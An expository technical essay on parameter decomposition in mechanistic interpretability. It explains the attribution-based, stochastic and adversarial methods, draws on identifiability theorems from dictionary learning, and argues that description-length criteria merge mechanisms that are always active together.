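# Identifiability of distinct mechanisms in sparsity-penalised decompositions of neural networks

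## Decomposing a trained network into parts that are rarely used

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for breaking a trained neural network into parts. A neural network turns an input into an output by repeated multiplication and addition with many numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, but nobody writes down what the resulting network computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. The first step limits what researchers can find in the other two.

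A mechanism is a part of the learned computation that does one job. Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms by searching for simple parts that the network needs on only a few inputs. This seems plausible, since a language model presumably does not need its knowledge of French geography to close a bracket. It is less clear how this search would handle two mechanisms that the network always needs together.

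### Weight matrices, rank and outer products

Most weights are stored in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. A layer of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix to get a new list, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The numbers that pass through the layers are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with every input.

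The simplest matrix that does anything is the outer product of two vectors:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Given the input $(x_1, x_2)$, this matrix computes one number, $3x_1+x_2$, and multiplies the vector $(1,2)$ by it. Every possible output therefore lies on a single line, and the matrix has rank one. In general the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. Change the 2 in the bottom corner to a 3 and the rank rises to two:

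$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\6&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Both splits use two rank-one matrices, and there is no arithmetic reason to prefer either. The same is true of real networks. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix can generally be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone do not show which pieces match mechanisms the model uses on its data. Choosing a decomposition therefore requires a further criterion.

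### Neurons, layers and sparse autoencoders

A network's architecture already divides it into parts, but these don't always match individual concepts. Early interpretability work studied neurons one at a time, where a neuron is one entry in a list of activations. Many neurons are polysemantic, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as responding strongly to two distinct concepts, such that interfering with those responses changes the model's behaviour on both. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, are also polysemantic, and that some representations spread over several layers.

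Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a good counterexample to the more pessimistic versions of this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that about 200 neurons accounted almost completely for the behaviour. That was about as compact as the best learned alternatives. However, the result doesn't show what else those neurons do on other tasks.

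The learned alternative in that comparison was the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that breaks up activations. It takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ from some layer and computes a much longer vector

$$\mathbf{f}=\sigma\big(E\,(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{a})+\mathbf{c}\big).$$

Training sets the matrix $E$ and the vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, and pushes most entries of $\mathbf{f}$ to zero on any one input. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ is fixed and traditionally replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each nonzero entry of $\mathbf{f}$. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. Sparse autoencoders have found many interpretable directions, but these describe the results of the network's computations. Parameter decomposition applies a similar preference for few active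 parts to the weights, which perform those computations.

### Three demands on a decomposition

All the weights of a network can be listed in a single vector. A component is a vector of the same length, so it can include weights from any layer. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed three criteria for a set of components. Faithfulness requires that the components sum to the original weights. Minimality requires that the network need as few of them as possible on any one input. Simplicity requires that each component involve as little computational machinery as possible, which in practice means a low total rank across the weight matrices.

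Each of the three requirements rules out a trivial way of meeting the other two. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as one component. This would meet the other two requirements, since the sum of the components would equal the network and only one component would ever be active, but it would not break the network into parts.

Without the minimality requirement, any division of the matrices into rank-one pieces is acceptable, including a neuron-by-neuron list. Such a list is perfectly accurate, but Braun and colleagues object that it is needlessly long and made of polysemantic parts, because it does not reflect which weights work together on which inputs.

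Without the faithfulness requirement that components sum to the original weights, one could train a separate expert network for each task the original can do and call the experts components. Any input would need only one expert, and no expert would have to resemble anything inside the original. Requiring faithfulness does not quite prevent this because, as Braun and colleagues observe, one can add a final component equal to the difference between the original weights and the sum of the experts. To rule this out, they need a strict definition of an unneeded component.

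Meeting all three demands leaves open whether a decomposition has found the network's mechanisms or only a tidy way of describing the network. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan asked roughly this of Lee Sharkey, one of the method's inventors, who was undecided. Sharkey suggested that even for a toy network, the builder's own account may be "the ground truth" only in the sense that rival accounts use more parts or more complicated ones. This question matters when two mechanisms always act together and the decomposition reports them as one part. Doing so is a mistake if mechanisms exist independently of the score, but not if a mechanism is whatever the best-scoring decomposition returns.

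### Judging whether a part is active

A part is active on an input if removing it changes the network's output on that input. Removing a part, or ablating it, means multiplying it by zero before adding the parts back together. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a lay account from the company behind the latest of these methods, uses the example of the fact that Paris is the capital of France. On prompts where that fact is irrelevant, removing it from the weights should leave the prediction unchanged.

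The strict version of the test also requires that inactive parts be removable in any combination, partially as well as completely. If two parts have effects that cancel, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so the strict test counts both as active. The expert networks fail this test, because removing the makeshift last component while leaving all the experts running at once ruins the output.

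Even this test has limits. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that ablations are not truly causal, because removals interact inside the model. Testing every combination is also impractical, since $n$ parts have $2^n$ combinations even without partial removals. The three main methods differ mostly in how they avoid checking them all.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, estimates the effect of removal from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one nudges the weights. The method combines the gradient with each component to get a score for that component on that input, keeps a fixed number $k$ of the highest-scoring components (on average over a batch of inputs), and runs the network again with only those. Training then reduces three losses:

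- the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights (faithfulness);
- the difference between the output of the $k$ chosen components and the original output (minimality);
- a smooth stand-in for the rank of the chosen components (simplicity).

The method recovered the correct decomposition of toy networks for which the researchers already knew it. One of these networks represented more input features than its hidden layer had dimensions, and the method found one component for each feature.

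With this method, each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results were sensitive to $k$, which someone has to choose in advance. Gradients can also be a misleading measure of a component's importance. If an attention head attends entirely to one word, its output may barely respond to a small change in the parameters, yet removing the component responsible for that attention could change the output greatly.

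*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced whole components with subcomponents. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, the product of one output vector and one input vector. A matrix may have more subcomponents than its rank, so the method can represent networks that compute more functions than they have neurons. The method also replaces the gradient scores and the fixed $k$ with a small trained function that predicts the causal importance of each subcomponent on each input. This importance is a number $g$ from 0, if the subcomponent can be removed without changing the network's output, to 1, if it must be kept in full.

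Training checks these predictions by random partial removal. At each step it multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between its $g$ and 1. A subcomponent with $g=1$ stays whole, while one with $g=0$ may vanish, shrink or survive, and the output should match the original regardless. One loss measures the mismatch when this happens in all the matrices at once, another when it happens in one matrix at a time, and a third keeps the sum close to the original weights. These losses alone have a lazy solution, which is to set every $g$ to 1 and remove nothing. The importance-minimality loss penalises that:

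$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance-minimality}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{c}|g_c^l(x)|^p,\qquad p>0$$

Here $g_c^l(x)$ is the causal importance of subcomponent $c$ of matrix $l$ on input $x$. When every $g$ is either 0 or 1, the sum is the number of active subcomponents.

There is no loss term for simplicity because every piece has rank one by construction. A mechanism that has rank two, or has weights in two layers, is therefore split into several pieces, which someone must then group into components. In the toy networks of 2025, the researchers already knew the groups. In a network nobody understands, the natural approach is to group pieces that are active together, but pieces of different mechanisms can also be active together.

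Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, keeps the random removals but also searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most, because random sampling can miss rare combinations that do severe damage. It also adds a penalty on how often each subcomponent is active. Some rank-one subcomponents served two unrelated computations on different inputs, and importance minimality does not favour splitting them, because one subcomponent is active on each of those inputs whether or not they are split. The frequency penalty does favour splitting them, because it is slightly higher for one subcomponent that is active half the time than for two that are each active a quarter of the time.

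There are five losses in total: two for matching the output (under random and worst-case removal), two for importance and frequency, and one that keeps the subcomponents' sum close to the original weights. Any remaining difference between that sum and the original weights becomes an extra piece, which must always be removable. Training started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end, 9,972 were still in use, and on average 205 of them were active at each position in a text. Bushnaq and colleagues also provided the first explicit procedure for grouping subcomponents into components, but they seldom used it because they found most subcomponents interpretable on their own.

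Later work on larger models has decomposed only parts of them. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposed only the mechanisms that a 12-layer model uses on two chosen prompts. Cao and colleagues applied a related method to single matrices of models as large as Qwen-3-8B.

### The shortest description

Minimality and simplicity conflict, since making the parts simpler usually means using more of them. The minimum description length principle measures both in bits. Peter Grünwald, in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, gives its two-part version, which explains data $D$ by choosing the hypothesis $H$ that minimises $L(H)+L(D|H)$, the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to state the data with its help. A more complicated hypothesis is therefore better only if it shortens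 the second term by more than it lengthens the first. The principle still leaves some discretion. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that a neural network's parameters must be rounded to some precision before counting bits, and that the choice of precision affects the trade-off.

Braun and colleagues derived their losses from this principle. For each input, they count the bits needed to state which components are active and what those components are. Describing a component takes more bits the higher its rank, and the researcher chooses a coefficient, alpha, that sets how heavily rank counts and therefore how readily components merge. A sparse autoencoder fits the same scheme, except that it describes activations. Neither count directly measures the real goal, which is a short account of the computation. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call the description length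 of the active weights "merely a proxy measure" for it.

In the same interview, Filan asked how the attribution-based method would decompose a car, where the steering wheel and the speedometer are both active whenever the car is on. Describing them as one component takes the same total complexity as describing them separately, the wheel's plus the speedometer's, but uses one component instead of two. Sharkey replied that the answer depends on which function of the car one wants to explain, and agreed that the method needs inputs on which one is active without the other.

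The data may contain no such inputs. If two mechanisms fire on exactly the same inputs, the network needs either both or neither on every input, and their weights have the same sum whether they are listed as one component or two. It is then unclear what in these criteria could tell them apart.

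## When a sparse decomposition is unique

Whether sparsity can separate parts that act together is an older question than parameter decomposition. It comes up in dictionary learning, which assumes that every data vector is a weighted sum of a few vectors from a fixed list:

$$\mathbf{y}=c_1\mathbf{d}_1+c_2\mathbf{d}_2+\dots+c_m\mathbf{d}_m,\qquad\text{with most of the }c\text{ equal to zero.}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{d}$ make up the dictionary and are the same for every input, while the coefficients $c$ change with each input. The researcher sees only $\mathbf{y}$ and has to find both. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to do this with activations as the data, and the second of its two matrices holds the dictionary. With many data vectors as the columns of $Y$, the decomposition becomes $Y=DC$, where row $i$ of $C$ holds the coefficients of $\mathbf{d}_i$ on every input. The support of an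 input is the set of parts active on it, which here means those with nonzero coefficients.

This is much simpler than a neural network's weights, and there are exact theorems about when only one dictionary fits.

### Harmless ambiguities and real errors

Some ambiguity always remains. One can list the dictionary in another order, or double $\mathbf{d}_1$ and halve its coefficient, or flip the sign of both, and the data stay the same. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, call a decomposition essentially unique if nothing else can change. Any other decomposition $D'$, $C'$ that meets the same constraints must then satisfy

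$$D'=D\,\Pi\Lambda,\qquad C'=\Lambda^{-1}\Pi^{\top}C,$$

where $\Pi$ reorders the vectors and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ multiplies each by a nonzero number. A decomposition is identifiable if the criterion and the data determine it up to changes of this harmless kind.

A decomposition can reproduce the data perfectly and still get the parts wrong by merging, mixing or splitting them. Merging replaces $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ with one vector, such as $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$. Mixing keeps two vectors but blends them, for example into $\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{d}_2$ and $\mathbf{d}_1-\mathbf{d}_2$. Splitting uses several vectors for one part, such as one copy of $\mathbf{d}_1$ for half the inputs and another copy for the rest.

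Nobody has the true dictionary for a real network, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines identifiability by comparing two training runs. With unlimited data, both runs should arrive at nearly the same dictionary and coefficients, up to order and sign. Researchers can measure this agreement. It is necessary for finding the true parts, since two runs that disagree can't both be right, but it isn't sufficient, because both runs may have merged the same parts.

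### Four patterns of joint activity

For two parts $i$ and $j$, four patterns matter:

- Always active: $i$ is active on every input, whatever $j$ does.
- Always together: $i$ and $j$ are active on exactly the same inputs, but not on all inputs.
- Nested: $j$ is active only when $i$ is, but $i$ is sometimes active without $j$. A part for jazz and a part for music might behave like this.
- Nearly always together: $i$ and $j$ usually appear together, but each is occasionally active alone.

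The co-activation rate from one part to another is the share of inputs activating the first part that also activate the second. The rate is 1 in both directions for parts that are always active together. For nested parts, where $j$ is active only when $i$ is, it is 1 from $j$ to $i$ and lower from $i$ to $j$.

Suppose that $i$ and $j$ are always together. Take any invertible $2\times2$ matrix $R$ and set

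$$\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{d}_i'&\mathbf{d}_j'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{d}_i&\mathbf{d}_j\end{pmatrix}R,\qquad\begin{pmatrix}c_i'\\c_j'\end{pmatrix}=R^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}c_i\\c_j\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product is unchanged because $R$ and $R^{-1}$ cancel. On inputs where both old coefficients are zero, both new ones are too. On all other inputs both old parts are active, so the new pair never has more active parts than the old. A criterion that counts active parts therefore does not favour $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$ over any of infinitely many mixtures. For example, if $\mathbf{d}_i=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_j=(0,1)$, the data vector $(3,1)$ equals $3\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{d}_j$, but it also equals $2(1,1)+(1,-1)$.

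Most sparse autoencoders allow only non-negative coefficients, which excludes some mixtures but not all. For any positive $t$,

$$c_i\mathbf{d}_i+c_j\mathbf{d}_j=c_i(\mathbf{d}_i-t\,\mathbf{d}_j)+(c_j+t\,c_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j,$$

and the new coefficients are non-negative whenever the old ones were.

A wrong dictionary can be sparser than the true one. If $c_j$ is always twice $c_i$, then $\mathbf{d}_i+2\mathbf{d}_j$ replaces both vectors with one active part. If $c_j$ equals $c_i$ on some inputs and twice $c_i$ on the others, the vectors $\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{d}_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_i+2\mathbf{d}_j$ need one active part per input, while the true vectors need two. The sparsest dictionary is then unique but wrong, and every well-optimised run would find it.

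Now suppose that $j$ is nested in $i$. For any number $t$,

$$c_i\mathbf{d}_i+c_j\mathbf{d}_j=(c_i-t\,c_j)\,\mathbf{d}_i+c_j(\mathbf{d}_j+t\,\mathbf{d}_i).$$

The coefficient of the second vector has not changed. The coefficient of the first is the same as before wherever $j$ is inactive. Where $j$ is active, $i$ was active already, so the count can't go up. It usually stays the same, and goes down only on inputs where $c_i$ happens to equal $t\,c_j$. (If that happens on all of $j$'s inputs, $i$ drops out whenever $j$ appears, which is one route to what the sparse-autoencoder literature calls feature absorption.)

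Any multiple of the parent's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ can be added to the child's direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, but not the reverse, because adding a multiple of $\mathbf{d}_j$ to $\mathbf{d}_i$ would force $j$ to become active on inputs that previously used $i$ alone. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the same identity and note that the old and new parts are active on exactly the same inputs. They restrict $t$ to negative values or zero, because they require non-negative coefficients and let the child's coefficient exceed the parent's. Under those conditions, one can hope to learn when each part is active, but not the child's exact direction.

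A part that is active on every input is a parent of every other part. One can add any multiple of its vector to any other vector in the dictionary and compensate by adjusting the always-active part's coefficient. If that coefficient is the same on every input, the part is a constant offset, which an autoencoder can store separately.

Parts that are nearly always active together can be distinguished in principle, but the difference in total activations can be small. Suppose two parts are both active on 980 inputs and each is active alone on another 10. The true vectors need $2\times980+20=1{,}980$ activations in total. Two mixtures that each combine both vectors need 2,000, because the 20 inputs with only one active part now require both mixtures. The true vectors therefore need only 1% fewer activations, a difference that a method allowing small reconstruction errors could easily miss.

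The margin may even have the wrong sign. Suppose the two coefficients are equal whenever both parts are active, and a second dictionary contains $\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{d}_j$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$. It uses one fewer activation than the true dictionary on each joint input, but one more on each input where $j$ is active alone, because $\mathbf{d}_j$ has to be written as a difference. In the example it needs only 1,010 activations. In general it needs fewer than the true dictionary whenever $i$ is active on more than half of the inputs where $j$ is active.

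Peng and colleagues describe a similar case. Someone who always sees a tree by a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. They argue that this creates pressure for separate words for tree and sidewalk. By the calculation above, the pressure depends on how often trees stand alone and on whether the amounts of tree and sidewalk vary independently.

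### What the uniqueness theorems require

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which a sparse decomposition is unique. Their dictionary has $m$ vectors, and each input uses at most $k$ of them. The dictionary must satisfy the spark condition, meaning that two different lists of coefficients with at most $k$ nonzero entries never produce the same data vector. They construct $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ such lists whose data vectors determine the dictionary, up to order and scale.

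The proof begins by counting the $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ parts. The construction includes $k\binom{m}{k}$ samples for each choice, and a rival dictionary has only $\binom{m}{k}$ supports to assign them to, so at least $k$ samples from each choice must also share a support in the rival. The coefficients vary enough that these $k$ samples span a $k$-dimensional space, so the $k$ vectors used from each dictionary must span that same space. The last step recovers the individual vectors from how these spaces overlap.

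The construction needs 43,200 samples for ten vectors used three at a time. For 4,096 vectors used 40 at a time, the size of autoencoder that Nelson and colleagues trained, there are more than $10^{96}$ supports. More importantly for co-occurring parts, the construction uses every possible support, including many that contain $i$ without $j$, so it excludes all three exact patterns.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, found that far fewer supports suffice if they have the singleton intersection property. This means that for every part $i$, the supports that contain $i$ have only $i$ in common. For example, if six parts are arranged in a ring, the pairs of neighbours have this property. Part 2 belongs to $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, which share no other part.

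Their theorem also requires that

- every part belongs to the same number of supports in the collection;
- the dictionary vectors in any two of these supports are linearly independent when taken together;
- each support has more than a certain number of samples, with sufficiently varied coefficients.

If the rival dictionary has the same size as the true one, its vectors match the true vectors up to order, scale and an error proportional to the noise. For ten vectors used three at a time, the number of samples falls to 2,410.

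Garfinkle and Hillar proved that their conditions are sufficient and left open whether they are necessary. For noiseless data, the nested replacement shows that some version of the intersection property is necessary. If every support in the data that contains $j$ also contains $i$, one can add a multiple of $\mathbf{d}_i$ to $\mathbf{d}_j$ and get a different dictionary that fits equally well with no more active parts.

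Cohen and Gillis studied dictionaries with no more vectors than the data have dimensions. For three vectors used two at a time, one can draw the problem on paper. After rescaling, the dictionary vectors are the corners of a triangle, and every data point lies on one of its sides or on the extension of a side. Finding the dictionary means finding the triangle. Nine points, three on each side, can fit two different triangles, which disproved an earlier theorem. But the same number of points divided four, three and two leaves only one:

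1. Suppose the line through the four points were not a side. Each of the three sides could meet it only once, so they would cover at most three of its points. The line must therefore be a side.
2. The three points on the next line are too many for the two remaining sides to cover one at a time, so that line is a side as well.
3. The last two points determine the third side.

In higher dimensions the sides become hyperplanes, each spanned by all the dictionary vectors but one. A data point lies on the hyperplane for part $j$ when $j is inactive. With $r$ vectors of which each input uses at most $k$, the decomposition is unique if each hyperplane has $\lfloor r(r-2)/(r-k)\rfloor+1$ points, any $r-1$ of which are linearly independent. Co-occurring parts can't meet this condition. If $i$ is inactive whenever $j$ is, the points on the hyperplane for $j$ never use $\mathbf{d}_i$, so they span at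 most $r-2$ dimensions and no $r-1$ of them are linearly independent. If $j$ is always active, its hyperplane has no points.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, use random samples instead of carefully chosen ones. Their dictionary is a square, invertible matrix with $n$ vectors, and each coefficient is nonzero independently with the same small probability. They measure sparsity by the number of inputs on which each part is active, which is the number of nonzero entries in a row of $C$. With high probability, a constant times $n\log n$ samples are enough to rule out every other dictionary in which no part is active on more inputs than the most active true part.

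The proof shows what goes wrong when parts co-occur. Any rival decomposition's rows are combinations of the true rows, and sparsity penalises a combination only on inputs where one part is active without the other. If two parts are each active on 10% of inputs, independently of each other, a combination of their rows is nonzero on about 19%, so it is much less sparse than either row. If the two parts are always active together, the combination is nonzero on the same 10%. If one part is active only when the other is, the combination is nonzero on no more inputs than the more frequently active part alone.

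### Recovering blocks instead of single factors

Research on causal representation learning has derived a similar condition in a different way. It tries to recover hidden variables, such as the positions of objects, from observations that depend on them nonlinearly, such as pictures. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each hidden variable depends on only a few earlier variables and a few observed actions. The method represents these dependencies as a graph and looks for the sparsest graph that explains the data.

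Their graphical criterion uses three kinds of sets: the variables that influence a given variable, the variables that it influences, and the variables that a given action influences. For each variable $p$, some intersection of these sets must contain only $p$. This is the singleton intersection property, applied to dependencies instead of supports. Suppose there are three variables and three actions, and each action affects a different pair of variables. Any two actions then have exactly one affected variable in common, so the criterion holds. The criterion fails if two variables are influenced by the same variables and actions and also influence the same variables, because every set that contains one then contains the other.

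The theorem needs further assumptions, including an invertible map from hidden variables to observations and sufficiently varied influences. In simulations with ten hidden variables, the right amount of sparsity regularisation made the learned variables match the individual hidden variables more closely. Most competing methods recovered the hidden variables up to a linear transformation but left them mixed together.

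In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) dropped the criterion and found that what one can still recover depends on the true graph. An "entanglement graph" lists which learned variables may still depend on which true ones, and these dependencies need not divide the variables into neat groups.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines block identifiability to mean that each learned block is an invertible function of one true block, while the coordinates within a block remain undetermined. Two dictionary vectors that are always active together are identifiable at best as a block. If nothing else interferes, the data determine the plane they span and their joint contribution to each input, but not which two directions in the plane belong to separate parts.

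In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found that a change of representation preserves every higher-level causal description built on a given set of blocks exactly when it transforms each block invertibly and reorders the blocks compatibly. In a small synthetic experiment, they transferred interventions on whole blocks between separately trained models, with roughly the intended effects. This supports treating a jointly active pair as a single unit, although it provides no way to intervene on one member.

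### Recent results for sparse autoencoders and circuits

The newest theorems for sparse autoencoders have the same exclusion. Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders with low reconstruction error learn nearly the same dictionary and coefficients if their dictionaries are well conditioned and the supports are rich enough. Richness requires, among other things, that for every part $i$, two randomly chosen supports sometimes have only $i$ in common. They describe this as meaning that no two parts always co-occur, but it also excludes nested parts, because two supports that share a child also share its parent.

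Peng and colleagues allow the size of the dictionary to vary. If every combination of $K$ parts occurs with sufficiently varied coefficients, then any smaller dictionary that fits exactly must use at least $2K$ parts on some input. For dictionaries that are too small and fit only approximately, they prove that the most common parts still emerge, provided that for each pair, the first is inactive on some minimum share of the inputs where the second is active. They state that parts that are active on exactly the same inputs are impossible to disentangle. For nested parts, they prove only that one can recover when each part is active, not its direction.

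Two other theorems sidestep the difficulty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves unique recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no input has more than one active feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown by identifying the smallest set that fits, but that set would count two features as one if their coefficients kept a fixed ratio.

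Real activations may not satisfy the conditions. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model. Nelson and colleagues measured how well the sets of active parts agree between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their most expressive autoencoder scored 0.997 on synthetic data with independently drawn coefficients but only 0.375 on activations from the language model Pythia-160M, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four versions they tested on Pythia. They attribute the disagreement to optimisation, but nested or jointly active features would also make runs disagree, and better optimisation would not fix that.

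Circuits, the subnetworks that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, can also be non-unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, unless circuits must be minimal, changing the basis of a hidden variable and adjusting the functions around it gives another faithful circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of candidate subnetworks grows so fast with model size that some of them must produce nearly identical outputs, and small differences don't change the model's decision if it has some margin. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, had already found such duplicates by enumerating the circuits of very small networks. None of these results depends on co-activation, so separating the parts perfectly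 would not by itself make an explanation unique.

### How weights differ from dictionaries

The dictionary theorems rely on assumptions that a weight decomposition does not meet. The first is linearity. In dictionary learning, each input has its own data vector, which is a sparse sum of the unknown parts. A trained network has only one weight vector, which is the sum of all the components. We infer which components are active from the network's output, which is a nonlinear function of the weights, and different weights can produce the same output on a given input.

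The theorems also assume exact zeros, while causal importances are trained predictions between 0 and 1. Nearly all of them describe the best-scoring solution without showing how to reach it, though Spielman and colleagues give an algorithm that provably finds the dictionary when the coefficients are sparse enough. *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) proves a weaker result for a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, a common substitute for counting the nonzero ones. It gives a nearly necessary condition for the true dictionary to be a local minimum, meaning that no small change improves the score. Gradient descent on the several competing losses of a parameter decomposition has no comparable guarantee.

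Weight decompositions also differ in their coefficients. The dictionary theorems require coefficients to vary in size or sign, because that variation determines the spaces that the vectors span. In a weight decomposition, a fully active component always has a coefficient of 1, since the components must sum to the original weights. This helps by preventing components from being rescaled. It also rules out the nested replacement in its simple form, because $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j+t\,\mathbf{d}_i$ don't have the same sum as $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_j$. But two components that are always fully active together now have coefficients in a fixed one-to-one ratio, so a single merged vector can replace both.

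## Why the shortest description merges parts that always act together

Two mechanisms that are active on exactly the same inputs take fewer bits to describe as one component than as two. Braun and colleagues derived this in an appendix to their 2025 paper because they wanted a criterion that would rejoin the pieces of a complicated mechanism. But the saving depends only on when the pieces are active, so it applies equally to two unrelated mechanisms that are active on the same inputs.

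### The price of naming a part

The derivation imagines a sender who tells a receiver which components a network used on one input. It has four premises:

1. A network uses only a fraction of its mechanisms on any one input, so the message needs to cover only those.
2. The sender names each active component by its number in a list of $C$ components, which takes $\log_2 C$ bits.
3. For each rank-one piece of an active component, the sender adds a score for how much that piece affected the output. Each score takes $\alpha$ bits.
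4. The best decomposition is the one that makes the message shortest on average.

The sender could avoid names by transmitting a score for every component in a fixed order, but with 10,000 rank-one components and 16-bit scores that would take 160,000 bits. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026 had an average of 205 active components at each position. Sending the names and scores of only that many components takes about 6,000 bits.

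Now take two rank-one parts that are always active together. Each time they are active, the sender can list them in either of two ways:

$$\underbrace{2\log_2 C+2\alpha}_{\text{two components of rank one}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\log_2 C+2\alpha}_{\text{one component of rank two}}$$

Merging the parts saves $\log_2 C$ bits, or 13.3 bits for 10,000 components. Both listings include two scores, so $\alpha$ cancels, and no finite value of $\alpha$ makes the separate listing shorter.

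For components of any rank, the cost of describing input $x$ is

$$L(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\big(\log_2 C+\alpha\,r_c\big),$$

where $r_c$ is the rank of component $c$, added up over all the weight matrices it touches. The first term puts a price on the number of active components (minimality) and the second on their rank (simplicity).

Merging is sometimes correct. In the interview with Filan, Sharkey described a toy network that compresses its input, rotates the compressed vector and expands it again. Every input needs the whole rotation, so Sharkey would want a single component for it. If the rotation acts on ten dimensions, ten rank-one components would take 293 bits per input (with $C=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=16$), while one rank-ten component would take 173.

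However, the bit count would fall further if the same component also contained everything else that the network uses on every input. For simplicity, Braun and colleagues chose by hand to treat the biases, which are constants that a network adds at each layer, as a separate component that is always active. Minimising the bit count would instead put the biases in the same component as the rotation.

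### What alpha can and can't change

The derivation introduces $\alpha$ as the precision of a score, but Braun and colleagues then treat it as an adjustable setting that controls the "resolution" of the decomposition. If $\alpha=0$, rank adds nothing to the description length, and the shortest description treats the whole network as one component, since every message must name at least one part. As $\alpha$ grows, parts have to act together more often before merging them shortens the description. Braun and colleagues conclude that every component has rank one in the limit of infinite $\alpha$.

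That limit needs a qualification for parts that always act together. Merging them saves $\log_2 C$ bits whether $\alpha$ is 10 or 10 million, although the saving becomes a smaller share of the message as $\alpha$ grows. The merged and separate listings have the same length only if names take no bits, so that rank alone counts. In that case, description length gives no reason either to merge the parts or to separate them.

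Even the tie assumes that the merged component's rank is the sum of the two parts' ranks. Suppose the two parts belong to the same matrix and read the same number from its input, so that they are $\mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{v}^\top$ and $\mathbf{u}_2\mathbf{v}^\top$. Their sum is $(\mathbf{u}_1+\mathbf{u}_2)\mathbf{v}^\top$, which has rank one. The merged component then takes $\alpha$ fewer bits to describe than the two separate ones, in addition to the bits saved by naming one component instead of two.

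Merging saves on names because the code for naming parts is rather wasteful. If a receiver knows that the speedometer is on whenever the steering wheel is, naming the speedometer as well adds no information, yet the sender still transmits its name at full length. A better code could use the correlation to convey the second name without any extra length, and the two listings would again be the same length. The preference for merging therefore depends partly on the choice of code, but a better code only removes that preference and doesn't create one for keeping the parts separate.

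The attribution-based method doesn't compute $L(x)$ directly during training, but its fixed number of active components creates a similar incentive. Merging a pair frees one of the allowed places for another component, which can bring the output closer to the original.

### Parts that are sometimes apart

Few pairs of parts in a real network will be active on exactly the same inputs. For other pairs, whether merging shortens the description depends on how often the two parts are active together. This matters most for the later methods, which produce rank-one subcomponents and then need to group them.

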